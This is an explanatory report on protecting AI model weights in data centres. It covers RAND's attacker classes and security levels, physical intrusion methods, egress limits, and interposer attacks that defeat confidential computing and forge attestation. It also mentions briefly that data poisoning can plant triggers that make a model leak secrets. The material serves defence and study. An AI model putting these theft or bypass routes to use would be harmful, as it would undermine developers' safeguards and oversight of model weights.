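# Physical security of AI data centres and model weights, and the role of the chief security officer

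## What an AI data centre holds and who might attack it

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Like any data centre, it needs electricity, cooling, network cables and staff to replace what breaks. Physical security protects the buildings, equipment and staff against intrusion, tampering, theft, observation and destruction. It matters more than usual in AI because a few sites hold models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and because someone who can reach the machines can bypass much of the software that protects them. In some companies the executive in charge is a chief security officer (CSO). Outsiders easily confuse this post with the chief information security officer (CISO), who protects data, software and networks.

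### Weights, accelerators and clusters

A trained model is stored as a very long list of numbers, which developers, the companies that train such models, call weights. Training adjusts these weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters that represent what the model knows. The file's size is the number of weights times the bytes used for each, so a trillion weights at two bytes apiece take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assumed in *Securing AI Model Weights* that files of this size help the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can shrink the file before sending it, which makes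 that assumption less reliable.

The chips that do the arithmetic are accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). One accelerator has too little memory to hold a large model and is far too slow to train it, so operators wire thousands of them together into a cluster that works as a single machine. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, takes fewer accelerators per copy, though a popular service runs many copies at once. The weights must sit in or next to the chips during both training and inference, so a developer can't keep them locked away while earning money from them.

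Training a model costs far more than using it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with an existing model costs less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that monitoring customers no longer matters once someone runs the model independently, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

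How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models) and others keep them secret (closed models). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A thief who steals a closed model to compete therefore gains perhaps a year's advantage, less than the "years of advantage" that Nevo thought possible in 2024. But Nevo worried mainly about abuse, where the lead matters less because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

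### Where the copies are

RAND lists five environments where a developer must protect weights: training; research on trained models; internal use by the developer's staff; public access through an application programming interface (API); and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. Each needs a working copy. Developers also keep copies that are not in use, such as backups and the snapshots that engineers save during training so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. Occasionally there may also be a copy on someone's workstation, which RAND's benchmark rules out from its second level of protection upwards. An attacker needs only one of these copies and can target the least protected.

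The buildings differ in who controls them. At a site it owns, a developer can choose the fence, the guards and the machines. When it rents from a cloud provider, the provider owns and guards the hardware, which the developer's engineers may never see. In a colocation centre, several companies rent space in one building. Each tenant typically has its own locked cages or racks, and the landlord runs the entrance, power and cooling. In an on-premises deployment, the model runs in the customer's building. RAND observes that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers, but Nevo pointed out that customers who share a server can sometimes infer what each other's applications are doing.

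Offices hold few accelerators, but the people who can log in to the systems that hold the weights work there, as do the people who know how the developer makes its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine that knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel to the 2024 study. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training technique is spread over code, documents and memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They accept that a company might reasonably give its weights a high level of protection and its techniques a much lower one if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

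### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security engineers classify the harm an attacker can do by what the owner loses. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone copies the weights but the owner still has them. Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone alters the weights, training data, software or hardware so that the system no longer does what its owner believes it does. Disruption is a loss of availability, as when someone stops the machines by cutting the power or burning down the building.

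A defence against one of these threats can be ineffective against another. Encrypting stored weights makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key, but does not protect against fire. Engineers can detect tampering by comparing the files on a server with a trusted reference copy, but this will not reveal that a thief has copied a file, because copying leaves it unchanged. A duplicate site keeps the service running if the main one burns. However, it will run a corrupted model if someone tampered with the model before it was duplicated, and it gives thieves a second building to target.

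Secrecy can conflict with availability. RAND's strictest security level bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. Tampering can also be a step towards theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who plant data in a training set so that a trigger later makes the finished model collect secrets or send them out.

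RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of model weights. It leaves integrity and availability out of scope, and it omits training-data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft. A site that meets one of RAND's levels has therefore met a standard for keeping weights secret, but this does not show that it could survive sabotage.

Security can also be divided into physical, cyber and personnel security. Physical security uses walls, doors, guards and cameras. Cybersecurity protects software, accounts and networks. Personnel security determines whom to trust, through background checks before hiring and monitoring for misuse afterwards. One attack can defeat all three. For example, a technician might take a bribe to plug a hostile device into a server. The guard rightly admits him because his badge is genuine. Either the vetting failed or he changed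 after it, and the device gives an outsider a way into the network. An insider like this is someone with authorised access who misuses it or whose access somebody else uses. RAND lists 38 attack methods, from exploiting software flaws to an armed break-in, and warns that spending on defences against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

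Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the 2024 study by Nevo and his co-authors, who wanted people to ask whom a system was secure against. Before the study, people tended to ask simply whether a system was secure.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts (the study's conclusion says 31): six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed several hundred published sources, and from all this they built five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, which this report calls attacker classes. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack was for each class against an average technology company with only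 basic protection. The scores helped decide which security level each defence belongs in. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, the defences against it go into the security level meant to stop that class, or a lower one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full definitions of the classes. The table summarises them and pairs each class with the security level RAND defines against it. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation.

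| Attacker class | People, time and budget | Examples | What the matching security level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers trying many targets at random | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
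| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million. Or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, some skilled in human intelligence or physical operations; a year; $10 million; state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
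| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; $1 billion; state infrastructure developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that a leading state runs more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but OC5 operations only rarely. A developer that fears such a state therefore has to guess how badly the state wants its model, which is harder to know than how capable the state is. OC3 awkwardly combines insiders with criminal gangs. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same and the defences partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the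 biggest risks to a system at that level.

Motives also change along the scale. Nevo described the lower classes as mostly seeking money or fun, while commercial espionage and national strategy become motives at the state level. He and his co-authors mostly assumed a foreign state that wants to copy the weights unnoticed. They add that a developer will find it much harder to protect the weights in a country whose own intelligence services use state power for operations at home. The classes fit saboteurs less well, because the budgets in the table reflect a thief's work of getting in, finding the weights and getting them out, preferably unseen. Someone who only wants to stop the machines can skip most of that work, for example by using a drone strike, which needs no access to the network.

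The definition of SL5 is more tentative than the others ("could plausibly be claimed"). RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still places protecting weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

The experts disagreed more about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thinks that past attacks refute the optimists, and that the pessimists overstate their case slightly, since states have sometimes wanted information and failed to get it. The experts also gave widely varying scores for physical attacks, but mostly agreed about digital ones. RAND reports a "center of mass" of opinion rather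 than a measured frequency, and its scores for physical attacks by states summarise some very different guesses.

The scores also refer to single attempts. If a method works one time in a hundred, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A low score is therefore little reassurance to a developer that many attackers want to rob.

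### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two. Both statements can be true because neither leak involved a break-in.

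The weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in 2023. By Nevo's account, Meta was giving them to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release them openly anyway, and one recipient seems to have published them early. Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in 2024. Mistral had distributed it quite freely to clients, and an employee of one of them uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company. These cases show that nobody can recall weights once they are public. They are weak evidence of how well a guarded site would hold up, since neither company was guarding its model closely.

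Nothing made public by late 2026 appears to have changed the finding, although some headlines might suggest otherwise. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) covers an attack tool that Symantec, a security company, caught with a decoy server. Symantec's researchers speak of a "stolen model", but the attackers steal only access. They run their own work on a model that its owner has left open to the internet, while the owner pays for the computing and the weights stay on the owner's machine.

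The lack of recorded thefts is better evidence about less capable attackers than about states. A criminal who published or sold a leading closed model would probably attract notice, so the lack of reports is some evidence that this hasn't happened. A state that wanted the model for itself would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not notice because it would still have its own copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence, the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. If a theft of weights in 2025 went unnoticed for that long, it could still be undiscovered.

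## How physical access can lead to stolen model weights

There is no public record of anyone stealing a closed model by walking into a data centre, but break-ins at other kinds of organisation suggest it is possible. A network's defences also run on machines, so a person with physical access to those machines can often get round the defences. Physical security also depends on network security, because many of the locks and cameras used to keep people out are computers on a network.

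### The seven physical methods

RAND sorts its 38 attack methods into nine categories, and the largest, with seven methods, is unauthorised physical access. Four others cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. Another covers attacks particular to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining three are supply-chain attacks, human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted employees) and unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps.

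For each of those seven, the table gives a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and a case, both from a 2024 RAND study.

| Method | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Intruders posing as overnight cleaners put keyloggers, which record keystrokes, on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Leaving hostile portable devices for staff to find | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A USB device from a car park on a Middle East base infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 |
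| Access to devices in other places | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | US border officers pressed a NASA employee returning from Chile to let them search his work phone |
| Evading electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Someone with a homemade device broke into dozens of hotel rooms through a flaw in Onity locks |
| Penetrating tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No theft, only demonstrated techniques, such as recovering encryption keys from frozen memory chips |
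| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Robbers incapacitated the guard at a Chicago data centre in 2007 and took servers |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup |

Some of these methods are cheap. RAND found a USB drive on sale for $80 that types commands as if it were a keyboard, and a USB cable for $180 that hides a chip for remote control. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said he had seen no reports of anyone using the cable in an attack, but he was sure someone at a technology company would plug it in if they found it on the cable shelf. An intruder doesn't have to reach the servers. RAND counts any cleaner or repairer as having physical access if they can enter a room containing a device that can log in to the sensitive system. Physical crime carries a higher risk of arrest than hacking, but a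 capable state can pass that risk on by hiring local criminals anonymously.

None of the cases involved model weights, and the two at data centres are imperfect guides to how someone would steal them. The Chicago robbers took equipment worth thousands of dollars, presumably to sell, from a site that thieves had already broken into three times in two years. If the servers had held encrypted weights, the robbers would have had the hardware without the key. In Myanmar the army was acting openly in its own country, whereas RAND mostly had in mind foreign states acting in secret.

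### What the scores measure

Each score gives a range for the probability that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND counts an operation as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remain. If a criminal gang scores 4 for leaving USB sticks in the car park, it therefore has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them.

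The scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks, which is why those for military takeover are low. RAND thinks an army could seize a data centre fairly easily, since it trains for much harder targets, but would probably face significant retaliation. The score of 2 for the most capable states is mostly a judgement about politics, so it would be a poor guide during a war, when the attacker has less to lose.

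The rows are hard to compare because the experts did not assume the same defences for every method. For most methods, they imagined an average technology company, which by RAND's benchmark would still keep its weights mainly in a cloud provider's guarded data centre. For a method aimed at a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. So the 3 for penetrating tamper-resistant hardware is for an attack on a specially protected machine, while the 3 for direct access is for one on an ordinary company.

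RAND offers some reasons why the experts disagreed more widely about physical methods. Academics seldom study the disputed methods, and in some cases only a few kinds of attacker use them. Digital attacks leave a much better public record. Researchers reported almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities in the decade before the study, and nobody keeps a comparable register of spies' break-ins. Much of the physical threat also comes from states, and the experts agreed less about states than about criminals. Four of the seven physical methods score 1 for every class below OC4, compared with five of the other 31. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so some of the physical scores may rest on a few opinions.

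Some data are available on less capable attackers. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, of which almost 12 per cent involved a physical element, though it warns that the collection may define "physical" differently. Most of the victims were also very different from frontier AI developers. Still, the figure suggests that only a minority of everyday data thefts involve physical access, which makes sense when so many organisations are easier to break into through their networks.

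### Why network security depends on the building

The argument that network security can't protect weights on its own has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.
2. The software that protects a computer relies on the hardware to carry out its instructions faithfully.
3. Someone who controls the hardware can make it do something else.
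4. So network and software defences can't, by themselves, protect the weights from someone who controls the machines that hold them.

RAND calls for developers to encrypt their weights even at SL1, but encryption protects weights on a stolen drive better than weights on a server in use, because the server needs both the weights and the key. RAND points out that an intruder can leave behind a keylogger or a piece of software, for example, and wait for an authorised person to unlock the data. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, improves protection for servers in use but still requires trust in the chip.

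Encryption also replaces a very large secret with a very small one. The 256-bit key that RAND expects at SL2 is 32 bytes long and may protect two terabytes. A key is small enough to be read from the electrical or acoustic signals that a computer gives off, whereas many experts think it infeasible to read a whole model this way, because the signals carry so little information per second. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 worth of equipment. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file.

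Software's reliance on hardware is easy to overlook because hardware usually works as it should. At Sumitomo Mitsui, a keylogger could record a password as an employee typed it, and anyone who used that password later would have looked like the employee to the bank's login system. Nevo adds that developers' trust in their accelerators is partly unexamined, because the built-in software of GPUs usually goes unaudited, unlike that of many other components. From SL4 upwards, RAND wants specialised hardware, rather than software or general-purpose hardware, to enforce the rules at critical points.

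The claim that control of the hardware is enough to defeat the software needs the most qualification. It is true of an ordinary server, given an attacker with some skill and time, but less true of devices built to protect secrets from the person holding them. This is why RAND's scores for penetrating such hardware reach only 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. The degree of control also varies. A visitor with a minute alone beside a rack may be able to plug something in, while a landlord's technician with months of access could replace a component. The conclusion still holds if only some of the machines that hold usable weights are ordinary servers, and at present many are.

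A developer could take the weights off the internet entirely. RAND gives digital attacks on isolated networks a score of 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so isolation stops most remote attackers. But it makes the building's physical security more important, because people still have to carry data and equipment in and out. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that had crossed to isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years, and it suspected states in every case. In the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, the attackers reportedly set up front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB device. Isolation can also fail by accident. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication with the internet happened about 300 times a year on classified networks tested for it.

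### When the attack starts on the network

A hacker can also make a break-in easier by attacking the electronic badges, cameras and alarms that guards rely on. RAND counts such attacks as a separate physical method, though it notes that the work is much the same as ordinary hacking. It gives the method a score of 5 for the most capable states, and no physical method scores higher for them.

In 2021 activists gained access to the security cameras of Verkada, whose customers included Tesla factories and jails. They could watch live video, search the archives and in some cases enter the customers' internal networks. RAND suggests that someone could use such access to find the cameras' blind spots or switch them off during a burglary, though the activists didn't use it to get into a building. Researchers at F-Secure, a security company, created copies of master keys for hotel locks made by Assa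 Abloy.

In the Onity case, an intruder did break in and needed only a homemade device, yet RAND's experts gave criminals a 1 for this kind of attack. The break-in is compatible with that score because a hotel room is much easier to break into than a data centre, which may have a guard behind the lock. The repair was also slower than software updates usually are, because every affected lock needed new hardware and Onity refused for months to pay for the replacement circuit boards.

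Cooling systems give attackers another connection between the building and the network. Thieves who stole the financial information of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, entered its network through the heating and air-conditioning system. An intruder might also go the other way, reaching the cooling controls from the office network and overheating the servers, though the Target theft isn't evidence that anyone has done this to a data centre. To address both risks, RAND's SL3 applies network security rules to every connected device, including thermostats, and forbids devices from holding credentials they don't need.

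### Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected system, and is meant to make large files such as model weights slow to steal. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 100 billion bits a second (100 Gbit/s) can move in 160 seconds. Under an egress limit of one million bits a second (1 Mbit/s), the same transfer takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

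| Route | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed to 4 bits per weight, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Network link at 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Network link with a 1 Mbit/s egress limit | about 185 days | about 46 days |
| Portable drive writing 1 gigabyte a second | about 33 minutes | about 8 minutes |

The right-hand column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, since models still work decently at that size. RAND recommends going further and setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because part of a model may be enough to be dangerous and thieves may find better ways to compress the weights.

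Slowing a thief down helps only if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months, which would be long enough to send the full file through a 1 Mbit/s limit twice. RAND therefore suggests much lower limits for researchers who run their own code on the weights, with a total output of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size each year, or 20 gigabytes for this model. RAND's own example exceeds that limit. It has 50 accounts, each with a quota of one gigabyte a month, so an attacker who controlled all of them could take out a complete compressed copy in ten months.

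RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts over egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. The two groups may have had different work in mind. A chatbot sends out very little data compared with the size of its weights. A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 20,000 words of plain English a second, though a popular service or one that produces video would need far more. Researchers are harder to accommodate, because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. Developers also sometimes have to move whole models, for example when they open a new data centre, so they need a fast route. RAND recommends that several people approve each such copy, including an executive such as the CISO. An attacker who could lift the limit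 on a 100 Gbit/s link could copy the weights in less than three minutes.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists "egress bandwidth controls" and two-party authorisation among the measures it introduced in 2025 to protect weights against non-state attackers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the company announced these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May of that year with its Claude Opus 4 model. In a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected the bandwidth limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

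Someone standing next to the server can avoid the egress limit. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second can copy the full file in about 33 minutes without sending anything over the monitored link. This is the best case for the thief, and it assumes that the machine accepts the drive, that one machine can read the whole file, and that the weights are already decrypted or the thief has the key. A developer can make each of these conditions harder to meet, for instance by disabling USB ports, as RAND recommends at SL3. But a person with enough time in the room could also tamper with the equipment that enforces the limit, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the owner controls the room.

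Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard isn't meant to stop everyone who might steal weights through physical access. The company's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, covers criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. Some of these insiders would be well placed to carry a drive out of the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design for sites that run finished models, in which few people may enter and some links can physically carry data in only one direction. This design limits connectivity and keeps operators from freely changing software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

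## Chips and servers that resist physical attack

Chip makers offer confidential computing to protect weights while a server is using them, even from the people who run the machine. It is designed mainly to stop an intruder who has taken over the server's software, and is much weaker against one who can open the case. In 2025 two groups of university researchers defeated it on servers with chips from Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less.

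### How confidential computing works

An AI server contains accelerators and a central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators. Confidential computing creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which covers part of the CPU's memory and can extend to the accelerators. On servers with accelerators from NVIDIA, the leading maker, the process works roughly as follows. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain the start-up, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes most of the later steps.

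1. Each chip contains a root of trust, a small fixed part that the user has to take on faith. With it goes a secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip, which gives the chip its identity.
2. At start-up the accelerator runs only firmware (its built-in software) that carries NVIDIA's signature, and the hardware blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The chip also measures what it loads, which means recording a cryptographic fingerprint that would differ if anyone had altered the software.
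3. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software computer inside the server. It encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, never possess.
4. The CPU and the accelerator each sign a report of their measurements. This is attestation. Someone elsewhere, such as the developer, checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the expected software.
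5. Only after these checks succeed does the accelerator release the keys for its protected session. A developer can apply the same rule to its weights and send the decryption key only to a machine that has passed.
6. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine decrypts them only inside the protected area. Encryption also covers the link between the CPU and the accelerator and the links among accelerators.

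Each kind of chip protects only its own memory, so data must be encrypted when it moves between them. In one method, the encrypted data is placed in ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read, and the accelerator copies it and decrypts it internally. A newer method encrypts the link so that the chips can exchange data directly, but both chips and any switch between them must support it.

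*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth among the ten most important projects in AI security. One attraction is that a developer could run a closed model on a customer's own servers and keep control of the weights. Physical attacks are most worrying in this setting, because the customer decides who may open the machine.

### What the user still has to trust

*PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large generative models, treats the hypervisor, the disk and other virtual machines as potentially hostile. It assumes that the CPU and the module behind TDX, Intel's system for confidential virtual machines, work as described, and that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator reports its own state correctly. It does not cover physical attacks, including tapping the memory connections and swapping accelerators.

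An outsider can't easily check these assumptions. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the workings of Hopper, the H100's generation of chips, from scattered sources because NVIDIA's design is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *AI Security Priorities* reports that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. It adds that the hardware maker controls the keys by default.

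Attestation shows which software is running, but a program with a flaw that leaks the weights will still pass the check if it is the program the developer expected. Protection also depends on the machine's settings. NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between accelerators in one of its multi-accelerator modes to improve performance, so a developer worried about someone tapping those links needs to know which mode its cloud provider uses.

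### The 2025 attacks on server memory

A server's main memory comes on removable modules that plug into sockets near the CPU. In all three attacks below, the researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its socket.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD servers with DDR4 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Tested on Intel 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 |
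| Protection defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Readable contents of SGX memory; false attestation for AMD virtual machines | Cryptographic keys from SGX | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |

SGX is an older Intel system that protects part of a program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness, the deterministic memory encryption in current server CPUs. The same data at the same address encrypts to the same result until the key changes, so someone who can't read the data can still recognise it when it reappears. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, identifies a second problem behind Battering RAM and WireTap, the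 lack of a check that data coming back from memory is intact and up to date.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board to redirect memory. Intel and AMD had responded to the team's earlier attack, BadRAM, with software fixes that added checks at start-up. According to The Hacker News (2025), the new board behaves normally during those checks and starts redirecting memory only afterwards. KU Leuven warns that the attack leaves no trace, and that an attacker might reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

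The other two attacks came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reported that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys directly from memory traffic. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it extended the work to newer memory and to TDX, which NVIDIA's accelerators require when paired with an Intel CPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same.

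Besides paying for the equipment, the researchers had to open the server, install the board and control the operating system. A brief visitor could hardly do all that, but a dishonest operator could, and so could a customer running the developer's model on its own premises.

The TEE.fail attack used the stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's half of the attestation, then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from the same machine. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted the result while the work ran with no protection. The attack worked without breaking into an NVIDIA accelerator because nothing reliably tied the accelerator's attestation to the machine that presented it.

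None of the three attacks extracted the weights of a frontier model, but TEE.fail suggests two ways to get them. An attacker could forge an attestation and persuade a developer's system to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, or tap a genuine, correctly configured server and take the key from its memory. In an attack similar to the second, the researchers read a private key from a protected area used by Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the network's master key.

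These results are consistent with RAND's low scores for amateurs and criminals trying to penetrate tamper-resistant hardware, because an ordinary memory socket isn't tamper-resistant. But they mean a developer shouldn't assume a server is tamper-resistant just because it supports confidential computing.

### The makers' replies and the available fixes

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as platforms the attack extends to, and maintains Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that such attacks are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

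Neither company is breaking a promise, because, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, both designed these systems for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. It still protects them from an administrator who tries to read the server's memory remotely, but not from one who has time in the room to connect a circuit board to the server.

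Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs, and *TEE Anchor* agrees that fixing the problem needs new hardware. The older version of SGX, made for personal computers, resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. However, it could protect only 512 megabytes, about one four-thousandth of the two-terabyte model used as an example earlier. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong encryption with large memory needs further research.

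In the meantime, some operators of blockchain systems are adding checks on a machine's location, or accepting only specific CPUs they know are in secure places. This should stop an attacker who forges an attestation on a computer at home. It won't stop someone who taps an approved machine in an approved building, because every check will still pass. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded cloud data centres resist these attacks better, since the attacker has to install something on the machine. The hardware therefore protects the weights from a physical attacker only as long as the building's security keeps the attacker away from the machine.

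Guards can't prevent every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Milan is an older design, and the result doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same flaw. But a developer that relies on attestation has to consider whether each approved processor's keys are still secret, as well as whether anyone has physically tampered with the processor.

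### Three kinds of tamper protection

Hardware can respond to physical interference in three ways, and manufacturers often combine them.

- Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone interfered with it. An example is a numbered seal over a server's lid that tears when someone lifts it.
- Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to open or alter in the first place, such as a chip set in hard resin that is likely to break if someone tries to cut the resin away.
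- Tamper-responding hardware detects the attempt and acts on it. Some hardware security modules, the devices that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys, erase their keys when a sensor registers drilling or an opened case.

A seal is cheap, but it works only if somebody inspects it and can tell a real seal from a copy. It might reveal that someone had opened a server to install an interposer, even if the attack left no trace in the server's software, but it can't recover stolen weights. A hard case delays an attacker, which is useful if guards are on their way. But it has to enclose everything that carries secrets. A strong case around the CPU alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the researchers attached their board outside the chip.

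Erasing data is the strongest response to tampering and the hardest to manage. A device can wipe a 32-byte key almost instantly, which makes any encrypted copy of the weights on that device useless. Unencrypted weights in working memory are harder to erase, because data can linger in memory chips after the power goes off, especially if an attacker cools the chips. False alarms are also disruptive, and a saboteur who wants to stop the service rather than steal from it might set off the sensors on purpose.

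### What the draft SL5 standard asks of accelerators

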